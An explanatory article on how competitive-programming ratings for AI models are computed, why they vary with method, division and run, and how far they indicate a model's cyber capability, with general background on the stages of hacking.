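# What competitive programming ratings do and do not tell us about AI cyber capability

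## What is a contest rating, and what does hacking software involve?

A contest rating is a number used to predict how someone will place against others in programming contests. The best-known scale belongs to Codeforces, a website that has run such contests since 2010 and had about 1.7 million registered accounts by the end of 2024. AI developers now publish ratings for their models on the same scale, and the ratings are high. In February 2026, Google reported a rating of 3,455 for one of its models, above the 3,000 at which the top regular tier for humans starts.

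A model's cyber capability is its ability to find security flaws in software and use them to break into computers. Governments, companies and security researchers want to know how capable models are at this. A high contest rating might be a warning sign, since contest problems and hacking both take skill with code, but that depends on what the rating measures and what hacking requires.

### A Codeforces round

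Everyone in a Codeforces round gets the same problems at the same moment and works alone. The site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, posted rules in about 2012 that set the default at five problems in two hours. Organisers still stay close to that default. (They go by handles, as all Codeforces users do.) *Codeforces Round 1099 (Div. 2)* (xoxo, 2026) announced six problems in two hours for 21 May 2026, and *Codeforces Round 1096 (Div. 2)* (wakanda-forever, 2026) offered seven in two and a quarter hours a few weeks earlier.

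Each problem is a short text that fully specifies the task, including the input format, the maximum input size, the required output, and the time and memory limits. A typical problem might give up to 200,000 roads between towns and ask for a program that finds the shortest route from the first town to the last within two seconds. Trying every route would give the right answer, but far too slowly. Contestants must find a method that is both correct and fast enough, then code it without mistakes. They submit a single file of code that reads the input and prints the output. The rules forbid the program from using the network or starting other programs.

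An automatic judge compiles the file and runs it on tests that the contestant cannot see. It immediately returns a verdict, such as accepted, wrong answer, or time limit exceeded. In a standard round, this first verdict is based on a small set of tests called pretests. The full set runs only after the contest ends, and a program that passed the pretests can still fail then and earn no points.

Speed counts, and so do failed submissions. djm03178, a user who wrote a guide to the scoring in 2024, gives the formula for standard rounds. Take a problem with a starting value of x points, in a round that lasts d minutes. A contestant who solves it in minute t, after w failed submissions, earns

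max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

points, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 1,000-point problem solved half an hour into a two-hour round, after one failed submission, therefore brings 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830 points. A correct solution never brings less than 30% of the starting value, however late it comes. The total over all problems decides the contestant's place.

Educational rounds and the easier divisions follow rules adapted from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team competition for university students. These rules rank contestants by the number of problems they solve, and break ties in favor of the smaller penalty. The penalty is the total number of minutes taken for each solved problem, plus ten minutes for every failed submission before it.

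Codeforces has its own meaning for the word "hack". A contestant whose solution has passed the pretests can lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read other people's solutions and propose an input that will break one of them. A successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50. This is the closest a contest comes to security work, since the contestant is looking for a flaw in someone else's code. But the site ignores any proposed input that violates the limits in the problem statement. Attackers of real software often look for such inputs, which the programmer assumed would never arrive.

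### What the number means

The rating comes from a generalisation of Elo, the system that chess players use. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, write out the formula at its centre. If contestant A has rating Ra and contestant B has rating Rb, the probability that A places above B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. P is then 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so A should finish ahead in roughly three contests out of four. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one, as in chess (Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* has the derivation).

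The formula uses only the difference between two contestants' ratings. A contestant rated 1,200 has the same chance against one rated 1,000 as a contestant rated 3,200 has against one rated 3,000. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to the rating pool, the people whose results against one another set the scale.

Codeforces uses these pairwise probabilities to calculate each contestant's expected place in a contest, which is one plus the sum of every other contestant's chance of finishing ahead. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) reports that before one Div. 1 round, the user tourist had a rating of 3,503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while the user Petr, rated 3,029, had an expected place of about 10.7. Contestants gain points if they do better than expected and lose points if they do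 worse. The system takes in only places, so it doesn't directly measure how a contestant reached a solution or whether the code would be useful outside the contest.

Problems have ratings too. In 2018 MikeMirzayanov rated the whole archive on the same scale as contestants. During a typical round, a contestant has about a 0.5 chance of solving a problem of equal rating, about 0.75 if the problem is rated 200 points lower, and about 0.9 if it is rated 400 points lower. This is the Elo curve again, with the problem as the opponent. A problem's rating reflects how people did on it under contest conditions, which can differ from how hard it is. One commenter on the announcement complained that a problem from a regional team contest was rated 2,500 only because nobody bothered to read its long statement, and thought its true rating was closer to 1,500.

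Codeforces sorts its rounds into four divisions, from Div. 1 (the hardest) to Div. 4, and gives each band of ratings a title. The table below lists the titles as given in *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows which divisions count towards a contestant's rating in each band.

| Title | Contest rating | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | up to 1199 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | 2, 3, 4 |
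| Specialist | 1400–1599 | 2, 3 |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | 2 |
| Candidate Master | 1900–2099 | 1, 2 |
| Master | 2100–2299 | 1 |
| International Master | 2300–2399 | 1 |
| Grandmaster | 2400–2599 | 1 |
| International Grandmaster | 2600–2999 | 1 |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 and above | 1 |

At least two people, tourist and a user called jiangly, have had ratings above 4,000. Google's model, at 3,455, is well inside the top tier but below the best human ratings. Taken at face value, its rating implies a 99.8% chance of placing above someone who has just reached Grandmaster.

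### What hacking software involves

A contestant starts from a page that describes the task, but someone who wants to break into a system usually has no such page. They may have a million lines of source code, or only the compiled program or the public side of a website. They first have to work out what the system does, which parts handle data from outsiders, and what its programmers took for granted.

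The next step is vulnerability discovery, the search for a flaw that an attacker could use. Most bugs are of no use to an attacker. An example of one that could be is a missing check in a program that opens image files. Each file begins with the picture's width and height, and the program sets aside memory to match. If the program doesn't check those figures, a file with false ones may cause it to write data outside that memory. The searcher starts without being told whether the program contains any vulnerability.

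A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real. In this example, it would be an image file that crashes the program. Researchers who only want to report the flaw can stop here, because the maintainers can now reproduce the crash and fix the flaw.

Exploit development means going beyond a crash and turning the flaw into a reliable way to make the program do what its owner forbids, such as running the attacker's commands. Modern operating systems have defences against this. Many of them, for example, shuffle the layout of memory every time a program starts, so that an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. Writing an exploit that gets past such defences on machines its author has never seen can take longer than finding the flaw.

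Even a working exploit often gives an attacker access to only one machine, and it is seldom the one they want. They then have to look around, collect passwords, gain more privileges, and move through the network towards the data or equipment they are after, preferably without being noticed. This stage depends more on how organisations run their computers than on algorithms.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal list of these stages, the seven-step "cyber kill chain": reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on objectives. It puts both finding vulnerabilities and writing malware under weaponization. Much of an attack therefore lies outside the part that looks most like programming, and some attacks need no software flaw because the attacker gets in through a compromised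 account. Guo and colleagues also found that tests of AI models barely covered the steps from delivery to command and control, which makes it harder to say how well any other score predicts a model's ability at those steps.

Two kinds of exercise stand in for real attacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the player breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can check the flag, much as the automatic judge checks solutions in a programming contest, and the player knows from the start that a way in exists. A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or models can try a multi-step attack, including moving from one machine to the next.

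### Two ways to read a high rating

Developers treat the rating as evidence of general ability. Google's release post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, lists the model's 3,455 rating alongside results on a broad academic exam, a set of abstract puzzles and the International Math Olympiad. The post does not mention security. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, similarly lists a rating of 3,206 under "Knowledge & Reasoning" in the model card for its V4-Pro, released in April 2026, next to 3,168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3,052 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pan and colleagues call the Codeforces rating the "de facto gold standard" for models that write code.

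Others have gone further. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, reported 1,673 for its model o1 and 2,724 for an early version of its successor, o3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects that a model has to fix, o3 also beat o1, by 22.8 percentage points. OpenAI concluded that better reasoning carries over from contests to software engineering. Guo and colleagues, who are security researchers, then took the same pair of improvements as a sign that attackers could make more use of AI than people had expected. (They have o1 at 1,891, over 200 points above the figure in OpenAI's paper, so even the inputs to this argument are not firm.)

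Pan and colleagues are more sceptical, and write that higher ratings rarely bring direct benefits in real software work. None of this settles the matter for security. Fixing a reported fault requires navigating unfamiliar code, which contests never require. But the model starts with a report of roughly what is wrong, while an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no such report.

Some model releases include both kinds of score. DeepSeek (2026) announced its V4.1-Flash model on 10 September 2026, and Build Fast with AI, a company that reviews models on its blog, relayed a Codeforces rating of 3,471 and a score of 88.1 on CyberGym, a security benchmark. Reporting the two scores together does not show that one explains the other.

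That assumption could mean two things. It could mean that the rating measures the same skill as hacking, so whatever makes a model better at contests also makes it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Or it could mean only that the rating is a sign of general ability, which hacking also requires. In that case the rating is not specific to security, and a good mathematics test might indicate hacking ability just as well.

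One of the two claims can be true without the other when a developer trains a model specifically for contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes such training on 22,000 selected problems. The test was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high-school students with a maximum score of 600 points. On the 2025 problems, the smaller of two models scored 130 points before the training and 291 after it. Its score rose to 468 with a method that generates many solutions and keeps correcting them. On the 2026 problems, a system built on the larger model scored 535.4 under the human contestants' limits, while the best human scored 498.27.

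If contests and hacking take the same skill, the training should have made these models considerably better at hacking too. If the score is only a sign of general ability, the training may have raised it a lot while barely improving that ability, in which case contest results would now overstate how well the models hack. Both claims predict a simple correlation between contest ratings and security scores, so finding one would not show which claim is right.

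## How is a rating worked out for a model, and what does the calculation assume?

Most ratings that developers report come from simulated contests. Researchers take a contest that is already over, have the model write programs for its problems, and work out where its score would have placed it among the people who took part. A formula then turns that place into a rating. There are several ways to do this, and near the top of the scale the choice of method can change the rating by hundreds of points.

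### Turning a place into a number

Qwen's *CodeElo* is a test that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models released in January 2025. It sends the model's programs to Codeforces through an automated system, so the site's own judge decides which ones are correct. The resulting score gives the model a place, m, among the n humans in the contest. The last step is to find the model's rating, R, from the humans' ratings, R1 to Rn, by solving

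m = sum over all humans i of 1 / (1 + 10^((R − Ri)/400)).

Each term is the probability, under the Elo formula, that human i finishes ahead of the model. Raising R makes every term smaller, so the equation has at most one solution. A computer can find it by trial and error.

As printed, though, the equation is off by one. Suppose the model comes second in a contest against four humans rated 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400. The equation then asks for a rating at which two humans, on average, finish ahead of the model. That rating is 1,800, the exact middle of the field. But a contestant with two people ahead is third, not second. Second place means one person ahead, so the four chances should add up to 1, and they do so at a rating of about 2,215:

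0.744 + 0.225 + 0.028 + 0.003 = 1.

(The terms are for the humans rated 2,400, 2,000, 1,600 and 1,200, in that order.) The right-hand side of the equation should therefore start with "1 +", as the Codeforces formula for the expected place does. The first English version of MikeMirzayanov's post on the formula also left out the 1, and a correction followed six days later.

The tiny field accounts for much of the 415-point gap. In a contest with 10,000 humans all rated 1,400, a model that comes second gets a rating of 3,000 with the 1 and about 2,880 without it. For a model in 101st place, the two versions differ by less than two points. So the error hardly matters for a middling model in a large contest, but it matters a good deal for one that finishes near the top.

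A printed formula can also differ from the program that produced the numbers. Qwen says it has published all of CodeElo's rating code, so anyone can check whether the program makes the same error. Another public program, from inclusionAI, the group behind the model-training project AReaL, errs in the opposite direction. It includes the 1 but numbers the places from zero, so a model in second place is recorded as place 1. No rating gives an expected place as good as 1, because even the strongest contestant has some chance of losing to somebody. The program therefore keeps trying higher ratings until it reaches a built-in limit, 100 points above the highest-rated human. It normally skips contests with 200 people or fewer, but if it accepted the four-human example, it would return 2,499. Second place in the same contest can therefore be rated 1,800, 2,215 or 2,499.

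New accounts can also cause errors. In about 2020, MikeMirzayanov announced that they would display a rating of 0 but count as 1,400 when Codeforces calculates rating changes. A contestant rated 1,800 has a 9% chance of losing to someone rated 1,400, and practically no chance of losing to someone rated 0. In a contest with 1,000 newcomers, this changes the contestant's expected rank by about 91 places. A program that uses the displayed ratings will underestimate how many people should finish ahead of the model, and will therefore give the model too low a rating.

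### What first place is worth

With the 1 in the equation, there is no finite solution for a model that finishes first. The humans' chances of finishing ahead would have to add up to zero, but the sum stays above zero however high R is. Any rating a program returns for a first-place finish must therefore come from outside the equation, usually from the upper limit of the program's search.

Codeforces does not have this problem with people, because an account's rating moves only part of the way towards its latest result. MikeMirzayanov explains that the system takes the geometric mean of the contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating for which that mean would be the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. When tourist entered a round with an expected place of 1.7, a win would have given a mean of about 1.3, which still corresponds to a finite rating.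 This method also makes human ratings slow to change. If an account rated 2,000 came second against the four humans above, its performance rating for that contest would be 2,215, but its actual rating would rise only to about 2,056 (before a small correction for inflation). Simulations usually skip this smoothing and average the performance ratings from each contest.

Wang, Lee and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia show how that can affect an average in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). They rated two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 51 contests from January to July 2025. They used CodeElo's equation without the 1 and gave each model eight independent attempts at every problem.

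Independent attempts have no natural order, which is awkward, because the 50-point penalty applies only to failures before the first correct submission. Wang and colleagues therefore average over all possible orders. If k of N attempts are correct, they divide the N − k failures into k + 1 groups: those before the first correct attempt, those between one correct attempt and the next, and those after the last. On average, the groups are equally large. The expected number of failures before the first success is therefore

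(N − k) / (k + 1).

If one of the model's eight attempts is correct, the method counts 7/2, or 3.5, failures and deducts 175 points, so a 500-point problem earns 325. The method deducts nothing for time, so a problem that the model solves in all eight attempts earns its full value, as if the model had submitted the answer the moment the contest began.

In the results by contest, ratings stop at a ceiling that is not part of the formula. In Codeforces Round 1011 (Div. 2), the smaller model came 170th and the larger one came first, out of almost 16,000, and both got a rating of 2,200. In Round 1013 (Div. 3), 852nd and 22nd place both gave a rating of 1,715. Each of these ratings is roughly 100 points above the top of the division's rating range. A search limit like the one in inclusionAI's program would explain them.

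Eleven of the 51 contests were in Div. 3 or Div. 4. The larger model won four of these but was not rated above 1,733 in any of the eleven, so including them lowered its average almost regardless of how well it did. In Round 1024 (Div. 1), both models solved nothing, finished last, and were rated 938. The equation has no finite solution for last place either, so the 938 did not come from it.

These details matter little for a model like o1, which was in the middle of the scale, but they matter more for the models of 2026. Google's reported 3,455 is close to the rating that tourist took into that round, so a model at this level would often come first or second in a similar field. At those ranks, leaving out the 1 can shift the result by a hundred points or more, and the strongest human present and the programmer's search limit determine the rating for a win.

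### Fitting all the contests at once

OpenAI got o3's rating of 2,724 from a simulation of 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, not by averaging performance ratings. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which describes the simulation, calls these Div. 1 contests, but only four were open to Div. 1 alone. The other eight were combined rounds that also had easy problems. OpenAI left out another contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and grading that was inconvenient.

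For each problem, o3 submitted ten solutions selected from more than a thousand samples, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed the full set of tests. Each solved problem earned the median score of the humans who had solved it with the same number of failed submissions, so OpenAI credited o3 with a typical human's speed. The total score determined o3's place in each contest.

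The next step is to choose the rating that would make the observed results most probable, which is called the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the four-human example, each candidate rating R gives a probability that the model loses to the human rated 2,400 and a probability that it beats each of the other three. Multiplying these four probabilities gives the likelihood of R, and the estimate is the R with the largest likelihood.

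That is 2,215 again, and the two would match in any field of contestants, because with the Elo curve the likelihood peaks where the expected number of humans ahead equals the actual number. This condition is the same as the corrected equation, so the 1 doesn't have to be added separately.

With 12 contests, the method finds the single rating that best fits all of them, and OpenAI averages so that the larger contests don't dominate. The rating is finite unless the model wins all 12, which makes this the best of these methods for a very strong model. However, it overstates the evidence by treating the comparison with each human as separate. If o3 gets stuck on an early problem, it falls behind hundreds of people at once, so the amount of evidence is closer to 12 results than to thousands.

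OpenAI checked the method by applying it to people, and it recovered their known ratings. OpenAI also compared o3 directly with everyone who had entered at least eight of the 12 contests. Both o3's rating and the share of problems it solved would have placed it among the top 200 active contestants. It solved 73 of the 102 problems, or 72%, while the best humans solved more than 85% of those they faced.

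The credit for speed makes a large difference. Before OpenAI had published its method, raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, asked what a model that answered instantly would need to solve to perform at 2,727. In one Div. 1 round, it could have done so by solving the first two problems and having an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated 2,100. Most people who perform at 2,727 solve harder problems but lose points for the time they take. This concern applies to the ratings in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which treats solutions as taking no time, but not to o3's rating, because OpenAI used median human scores.

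### Rating the model against the problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does not use the human standings. It applies the Elo curve with each problem as the model's opponent, as Codeforces does when rating problems, so the problem's rating and the model's rating r give the probability p that the model solves it.

The calculation starts from a prior, an assumption about the rating made before looking at any results, which here is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score for each candidate rating r is the sum of ln p for every problem the model solved and ln(1 − p) for every problem it failed, minus (r − μ)²/(2σ²), a penalty that grows with distance from the prior mean. The r with the highest score becomes the rating. The margin of error depends on how sharply the score falls on either side of that r, and a sharper fall means a more precise estimate.

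Suppose a model solves problems rated 1,800 and 2,200 but fails one rated 2,600. Without a prior, its rating would be about 2,414. With a prior mean (μ) of 1,500 and a standard deviation (σ) of 400, it drops to about 2,125. With hundreds of problems, the prior would normally have little effect, but it still strongly affects the rating of a model that solves nearly all or nearly none of them. The description of the method does not give the actual values of μ and σ.

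The method improves on a plain pass rate by giving more credit for hard problems than for easy ones. It also ignores speed. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant answers gives a model a "free boost" of 200 to 300 points, and say that their approach removes it. Time pressure still affects the result, because the problem ratings come from people who were competing against the clock. As raoxj points out, the same problem can get a higher rating as the sixth problem of a combined round than as the third of a Div. 1 round, because fewer people reach it with enough time left. A model with no deadline then gets extra credit for solving a problem whose rating partly reflects how few people had time for it.

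### Does a model fit the curve?

All of these methods assume that a single number can describe a contestant's skill. They also assume that the chance of success follows the Elo curve, a logistic (S-shaped) curve that approaches but never reaches 0 or 1, and that this curve is the same for models as for people. Combining results from different contests also assumes that the contests are interchangeable.

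Under this curve, a contestant with an even chance of solving a problem rated 2,400 should solve one rated 1,400 about 99.7% of the time. This is believable for people, who usually learn the easier techniques on the way to the harder ones, but a model may not have learned in that order.

OpenAI's appendix lists o3's result on every problem, so the Elo curve's predictions can be tested. The third column below shows what the curve predicts for a contestant rated 2,724, and the last column shows how many problems o3 solved with its ten submissions.

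| Problem rating | Problems | Expected to be solved | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1,400 | 28 | 28.0 | 28 |
| 1,700–1,900 | 10 | 10.0 | 9 |
| 2,000–2,400 | 22 | 20.6 | 20 |
| 2,500–2,900 | 18 | 9.4 | 13 |
| 3,000–3,500 | 24 | 1.2 | 3 |

At this level, the fit is fairly good. o3 solved every problem rated 1,400 or below, as a strong human would. It failed only three problems rated below 2,500. Two of those were the last problems of their rounds, which are normally the hardest, so their ratings of 1,900 and 2,000 are probably wrong. o3 did better than expected on the hard problems, perhaps partly because of the ten submissions and the lack of a deadline.

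Single samples gave very different results, which no single rating can explain. In Codeforces Round 934 (Div. 1), o3's samples were correct 10% of the time on the first problem, rated 1,300. On the second, rated 2,000, only one of 1,162 samples was correct, and that problem was the third of the three failures. Yet 14% of samples solved a problem rated 2,300, and 73% solved one rated 2,400. The 10% success rate on the first problem implies a rating of about 920, while the 73% on the last implies about 2,570. In another contest, 12% of samples solved a problem rated 3,400. Allowing ten submissions hid much of this unevenness, because a model that is right one time in ten still has a good chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

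One odd contest would be weak evidence, because a problem's rating is an average over many people, and any one of them might get stuck on a particular easy problem. But Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models, which solved some very hard problems and failed fairly easy ones in the same contest. In Round 1004 (Div. 1), their larger model failed the first two problems in all eight attempts but solved the third and fourth. Its place in the contest gave it a rating of 2,339, which would make a human an International Master.

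This weakens one argument for inferring hacking ability from a rating. An employer who hires an International Master can expect them to rarely fail at routine programming, because people with that rating have nearly always mastered the basics. That expectation relies on how skills go together in people. A model with the same rating has earned a similar number of points, possibly from a different mix of problems, and we can't tell from the rating alone whether it has the other abilities such a person would have. Even within contests, a model's performance can vary widely by type of problem, which a single rating doesn't show. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues rated the same model at 1,923 on one type of problem and 2,495 on another.

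Their results also provide a test of whether models follow the human curve. Because the method corrects for difficulty, a model that does should get about the same rating from easy contests as from hard ones. Ten models averaged 1,422 in the easier Div. 4 contests and 1,111 in the harder combined Div. 1 and Div. 2 rounds, and all ten did worse in the combined rounds. The models' success may fall more steeply with difficulty than people's does, or the harder rounds may contain more of the kinds of problem that models find difficult. The prior could also play a part. However, o3 did slightly better on hard problems than the curve predicts, so no simple correction would suit every model.

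The Elo formula is least reliable for large rating gaps. It predicts that a contestant rated 800 points above everyone in a field of 10,000 will finish behind about 99 of them, because each has a 1% chance of an upset. This is why a place as low as 170th could take a model to the rating ceiling in a Div. 2 round. Small errors in these probabilities add up across thousands of people. If the true chance of an upset at that gap were 0.1%, only about ten people would finish ahead, and a model that really was 800 points better than the field would get a rating several hundred points too high.

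The last assumption is that contests are interchangeable. Codeforces often runs a round in two versions, Div. 1 and Div. 2, that share some problems. In Round 1028, Wang and colleagues' larger model got a rating of 2,673 from the Div. 1 version but only 2,018 from the Div. 2 version, even though it came fifth out of more than 18,000 in Div. 2. The smaller model came 339th in Div. 2 and also got 2,018, so the ceiling accounts for at least part of the gap. Averaging the larger model's two ratings gives a number that describes neither result. Zheng and colleagues also found, in *When Elo Lies*, that the choice of contests could change the same model's rating by up to 1,122 points.

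## How much does a rating change when only the test changes?

The 1,122-point difference comes from one of three experiments by Zheng and colleagues. In each, they kept the models fixed and changed only the order of submissions, the division, or the run.

They started with 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025. After dropping problems whose answers they could not check, they had 37 complete contests with 260 problems, though their count by division adds up to only 35 contests. Codeforces keeps most of its tests private, so they used a language model to write difficult inputs and the official solutions to get the right outputs. This brought the total to 13,691 tests, about 53 per problem. For problems with several right answers, they had another model write a program to check answers. The five models in the study were DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's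 o4-mini.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that weak tests can let wrong programs pass. A faulty checking program could also reject correct ones. These errors hardly matter in a comparison of two orders of the same submissions, but they could distort a comparison between divisions. Each experiment used only eight of the 37 contests, two per division, so a judging error on one problem could change a division's average substantially.

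### The order of submissions

Zheng and colleagues compared the best and worst orders for submitting a model's programs. The best order starts with a correct program, while the worst starts with all the failures, each of which incurs the 50-point penalty. If one of a model's nine samples is correct, the model scores 1,000 points on a 1,000-point problem in the best order and 600 in the worst. Qwen3's ratings under the two orders differed by 394 points in Codeforces Round 1028 (Div. 2). For three of the other models, the largest reported gaps were between 236 and 320 points.

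These are extremes. No developer could choose the best order without knowing in advance which samples were correct, and a random order would normally fall somewhere in between. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average gap between the extremes grew from 17 to 70 points as the number of samples rose from three to nine.

The effect of a penalty on the rating depends on how many people have similar scores. The two Nvidia models that Wang and colleagues tested solved the same three problems in Codeforces Round 1001, but the smaller one had more failed attempts before solving them and scored 108 points less. As a result, it ranked 599 places lower and its rating was 124 points lower. In Round 1022 (Div. 2), where the models again solved the same problems, a 75-point gap in score made a difference of only 37 places and five rating points.

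For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind reshuffled its model's samples and repeated the evaluation to see how much their order affected the results.

### The division

In the second experiment, each model produced three samples per problem, which were submitted in the worst order. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 fell from 2,388.5 in Div. 1 to 1,500.5 in Div. 4, and MiniMax-M2 from 2,054 to 1,500.5.

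Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 have Div. 4 ratings within half a point of each other, probably because a weak field limits the rating a model can get. If the best human in a Div. 4 contest had 1,399, the highest rating at which such contests count, inclusionAI's program would give a winner 1,498. Wang and colleagues' models got 1,503 for winning Round 1017 (Div. 4). The average of these two ratings is 1,500.5. If Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 reached the limit in two such contests, their Div. 4 ratings show only that they were too strong for the field, and the apparent fall from Div. 1 is not evidence about their ability.

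DeepSeek v3.1's rating of 948 is far below the limit, so the limit cannot explain it. The model must have failed easy problems that the other two solved, or lost points to a faulty checker. Two contests are too few to tell a real weakness from bad luck. Even within Div. 2, the model's rating was 2,242 in one contest and 1,898 in the other.

Div. 1 has the opposite problem, because a model that solves nothing still gets a rating. MiniMax-M2's two Div. 1 ratings average 2,054, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1,352. For two numbers, the standard deviation is the gap between them divided by √2, so the ratings must be about 1,912 apart, at about 3,010 and 1,098. DeepSeek v3.1 also got 1,098 in one of the Div. 1 contests, which suggests that this is the rating for solving nothing. MiniMax-M2 therefore seems to have performed like a Legendary Grandmaster in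 one contest and solved no problems in the other, so its average would be a poor prediction of its rating in either.

### Running the same test again

The third experiment ran the same eight contests three times, again with three samples in the worst order. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 1,365 in the first run and 1,580 in the third, while Kimi K2's three averages stayed within 29 points of each other.

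A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. If 30% of a model's samples are correct on some problem, three samples will all be wrong in about a third of runs (0.7³ = 0.34). In one Div. 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. Averaging over eight contests reduces that difference to 168 points. Two such changes would account for nearly all of MiniMax-M2's 349-point range.

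The size of the jump depends heavily on the arbitrary rating given to a model that solves no problems. The rating limits may also partly explain why Kimi K2's rating stayed steady, because a model that reaches the same limit in every run gets the same rating every time.

### How many contests are enough?

Averaging over more contests reduces the role of luck. In *CodeElo*, Qwen found that a model's rating typically has a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from contest to contest, but that the average over 54 contests has one of only about 50. This follows from the square-root rule. If single ratings have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation, called its standard error, of

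s / √n.

With s = 400 and n = 54, that is 54 points.

A comparison between two models needs more contests, because both averages are uncertain. If each model takes its own set of n contests, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. For a difference of D points, this requires

n = 8s² / D².

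To establish a 100-point difference, each model therefore needs 72 contests if s is 300, 128 if s is 400, and 200 if s is 500. A 50-point difference takes four times as many. These numbers are minimums, because if one model really is 100 points better, chance will put the measured difference below 100 about half the time, and the test will then fail to detect the difference.

Giving both models the same contests makes the comparison much more precise, because a contest that suits one often suits the other. In Wang and colleagues' results, the larger model averaged about 140 points more than the smaller one over 51 contests. If the two had taken separate sets of contests, this difference would have had a standard error of about 73 points and fallen just short of the rule of thumb. But they took the same contests, and the gap between them varied from contest to contest with a standard deviation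 of only about 300 points. The standard error is then 300/√51, or 42 points, and the difference is more than three times as large. With the same standard deviation, 36 shared contests would be enough for a 100-point difference to meet the rule of thumb.

This figure may not carry over to other pairs of models. The two Nvidia models got the same rating in 26 of the 51 contests, often because both had reached the limit. The limits hide some of the difference and make it look steadier.

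Averaging over more contests does not remove an error that shifts every result in the same direction. Two hundred Div. 2 contests that can measure ratings only up to about 2,200 would give a very precise average, but it still could not distinguish a model at 2,600 from one at 3,400. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the successor to Wang and colleagues' paper, reports that a newer model came second of 18,159 in Educational Round 176 and received a rating of 2,198, the same rating the older models had received there for 73rd place.

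The new list of contests also leaves out the Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds that were in the earlier list, at least up to Round 1028. Removing all eleven of those rounds from the earlier averages would raise the smaller old model's rating by about 30 points and the larger one's by about 70. Anyone measuring progress from the old ratings to the new ones would have to subtract this increase from the apparent gain.

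### Why DeepSeek-R1 has two ratings

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the R1 model a rating of 2,029 in January. A few months later, DeepSeek listed the original R1 at 1,530. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a downward revision of the score for the same model version.

DeepSeek's documents suggest that the test changed. The 2,029 came from ten Div. 2 contests, while the 1,530 comes from a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1" in the model card for an update called R1-0528. The maximum answer length had also doubled, from about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to 64,000, but that should have helped the model.

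Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 400 per contest, an average of ten has a standard error of 126 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of 179. The drop was 499. (The model card does not give the number of Div. 1 contests, so this is only a rough check.)

A move to Div. 1 can push a rating either way. Six of the rounds in Wang and colleagues' results had both a Div. 1 and a Div. 2 version:

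| Model | Average in Div. 2 versions | Average in Div. 1 versions | Div. 1 contests with nothing solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8 billion parameters) | 1,711 | 1,586 | 3 of 6 |
| Larger (14 billion parameters) | 1,898 | 1,993 | 1 of 6 |

The smaller model lost 125 points because it often solved no problems, while the larger one gained 95 because the Div. 2 limit no longer held its rating down. Failing every problem in several of the Div. 1 contests would also explain R1's drop.

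The confusion matters most for the updated model, which the same card rates at 1,930. Someone who compared that with the 2,029 from January would conclude that the update had made R1 about 100 points worse, although the updated model scored 400 points higher than the original on the same Div. 1 test.

### What a report needs to state

DeepSeek has since described its test more explicitly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) specifies 14 Div. 1 contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems in total. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek runs ten of them, in random order, against expert-written tests. The contest rating is the average over all possible selections and orders of the ten, so it doesn't depend on luck in choosing or ordering them. The overall rating is the average of the 14 contest ratings.

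Fourteen contests are still too few to separate V4-Pro from GPT-5.4, which is only 38 points behind it in DeepSeek's model card. Even if both models took the same contests, and the gap between them varied as little as it did for the two Nvidia models, the standard error of that gap would be about 80 points.

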